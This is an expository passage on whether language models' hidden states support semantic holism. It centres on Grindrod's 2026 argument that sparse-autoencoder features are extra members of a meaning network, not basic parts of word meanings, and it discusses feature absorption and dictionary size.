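If Chiang's comparison is right, researchers should find a vast number of correlations in the hidden states, such as one between "supply is low" and "prices rise", but no general grasp of economics. If Sutskever is right, they should find circuits that many tasks share, though the form of those circuits doesn't follow from his argument. Yetman expects states that causally guide behaviour, and leaves open whether they concern the world or only text. Experiments by Vafa and colleagues make it likely that some of these states are useful for one task and misleading for another.

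None of this settles how a model represents a word's meaning. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether language models support holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words in the language. Words with similar meanings tend to lie close together in a model's hidden states. Different models place these words at different coordinates, but a word can have the same nearest neighbours in each. On the holistic view, this network of neighbours captures the word's meaning, and the coordinates are only a way to store it.

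Sparse autoencoders seem to support a rival view, in which each word gets its meaning from a list of basic parts. If a hidden state is a sum of features, perhaps "king" means what it does because the model combines features such as masculine, royal and leader. A word's neighbours would then follow from its parts.

Grindrod replies that features can add up to the right hidden state without being parts of the meaning. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable, but they wouldn't be units of meaning. He also looks at which features respond to "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest is a feature for "grow" and its inflections, which hardly divides the word's meaning into smaller parts. Others respond to "-ing" endings and to words that predict "me" or "myself".

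Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. To keep few features active, a larger autoencoder may learn "blue square" as a single feature where a smaller one learns "blue" and "square". With absorption, a feature for women's names may fail to activate on "Lily" because that name has its own feature. Such features reflect the constraint that few be active at once, as well as what the language model represents. A dictionary of 34 million features has far more entries than the model's vocabulary has tokens, and it is hard to regard them all as basic.

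Grindrod therefore treats features as extra members of the network, on a par with words. Like words, features can have neighbours, since those with related meanings lie near each other. The experiments with toy autoencoders fit this picture to some extent, because the direction of "December" depended on how often it occurred with "Christmas" and with the other months. But these experiments concern how a neural network arranges its directions, and a holist would still have to show that this arrangement gives words their meanings.

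Grindrod's defence depends on being able to count the features. Between any two directions lies a third, which seems to allow infinitely many features, but a network needs separate points. He answers that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. That is plausible for this pair but less so for shades of colour or degrees of certainty, and he accepts that some meanings are continuous. He also relies on people's intuitions about meaning to answer a question about a model's internals. Researchers could test his answer by gradually moving a hidden state from one feature to a related one and checking whether the model's predictions jump or change smoothly.
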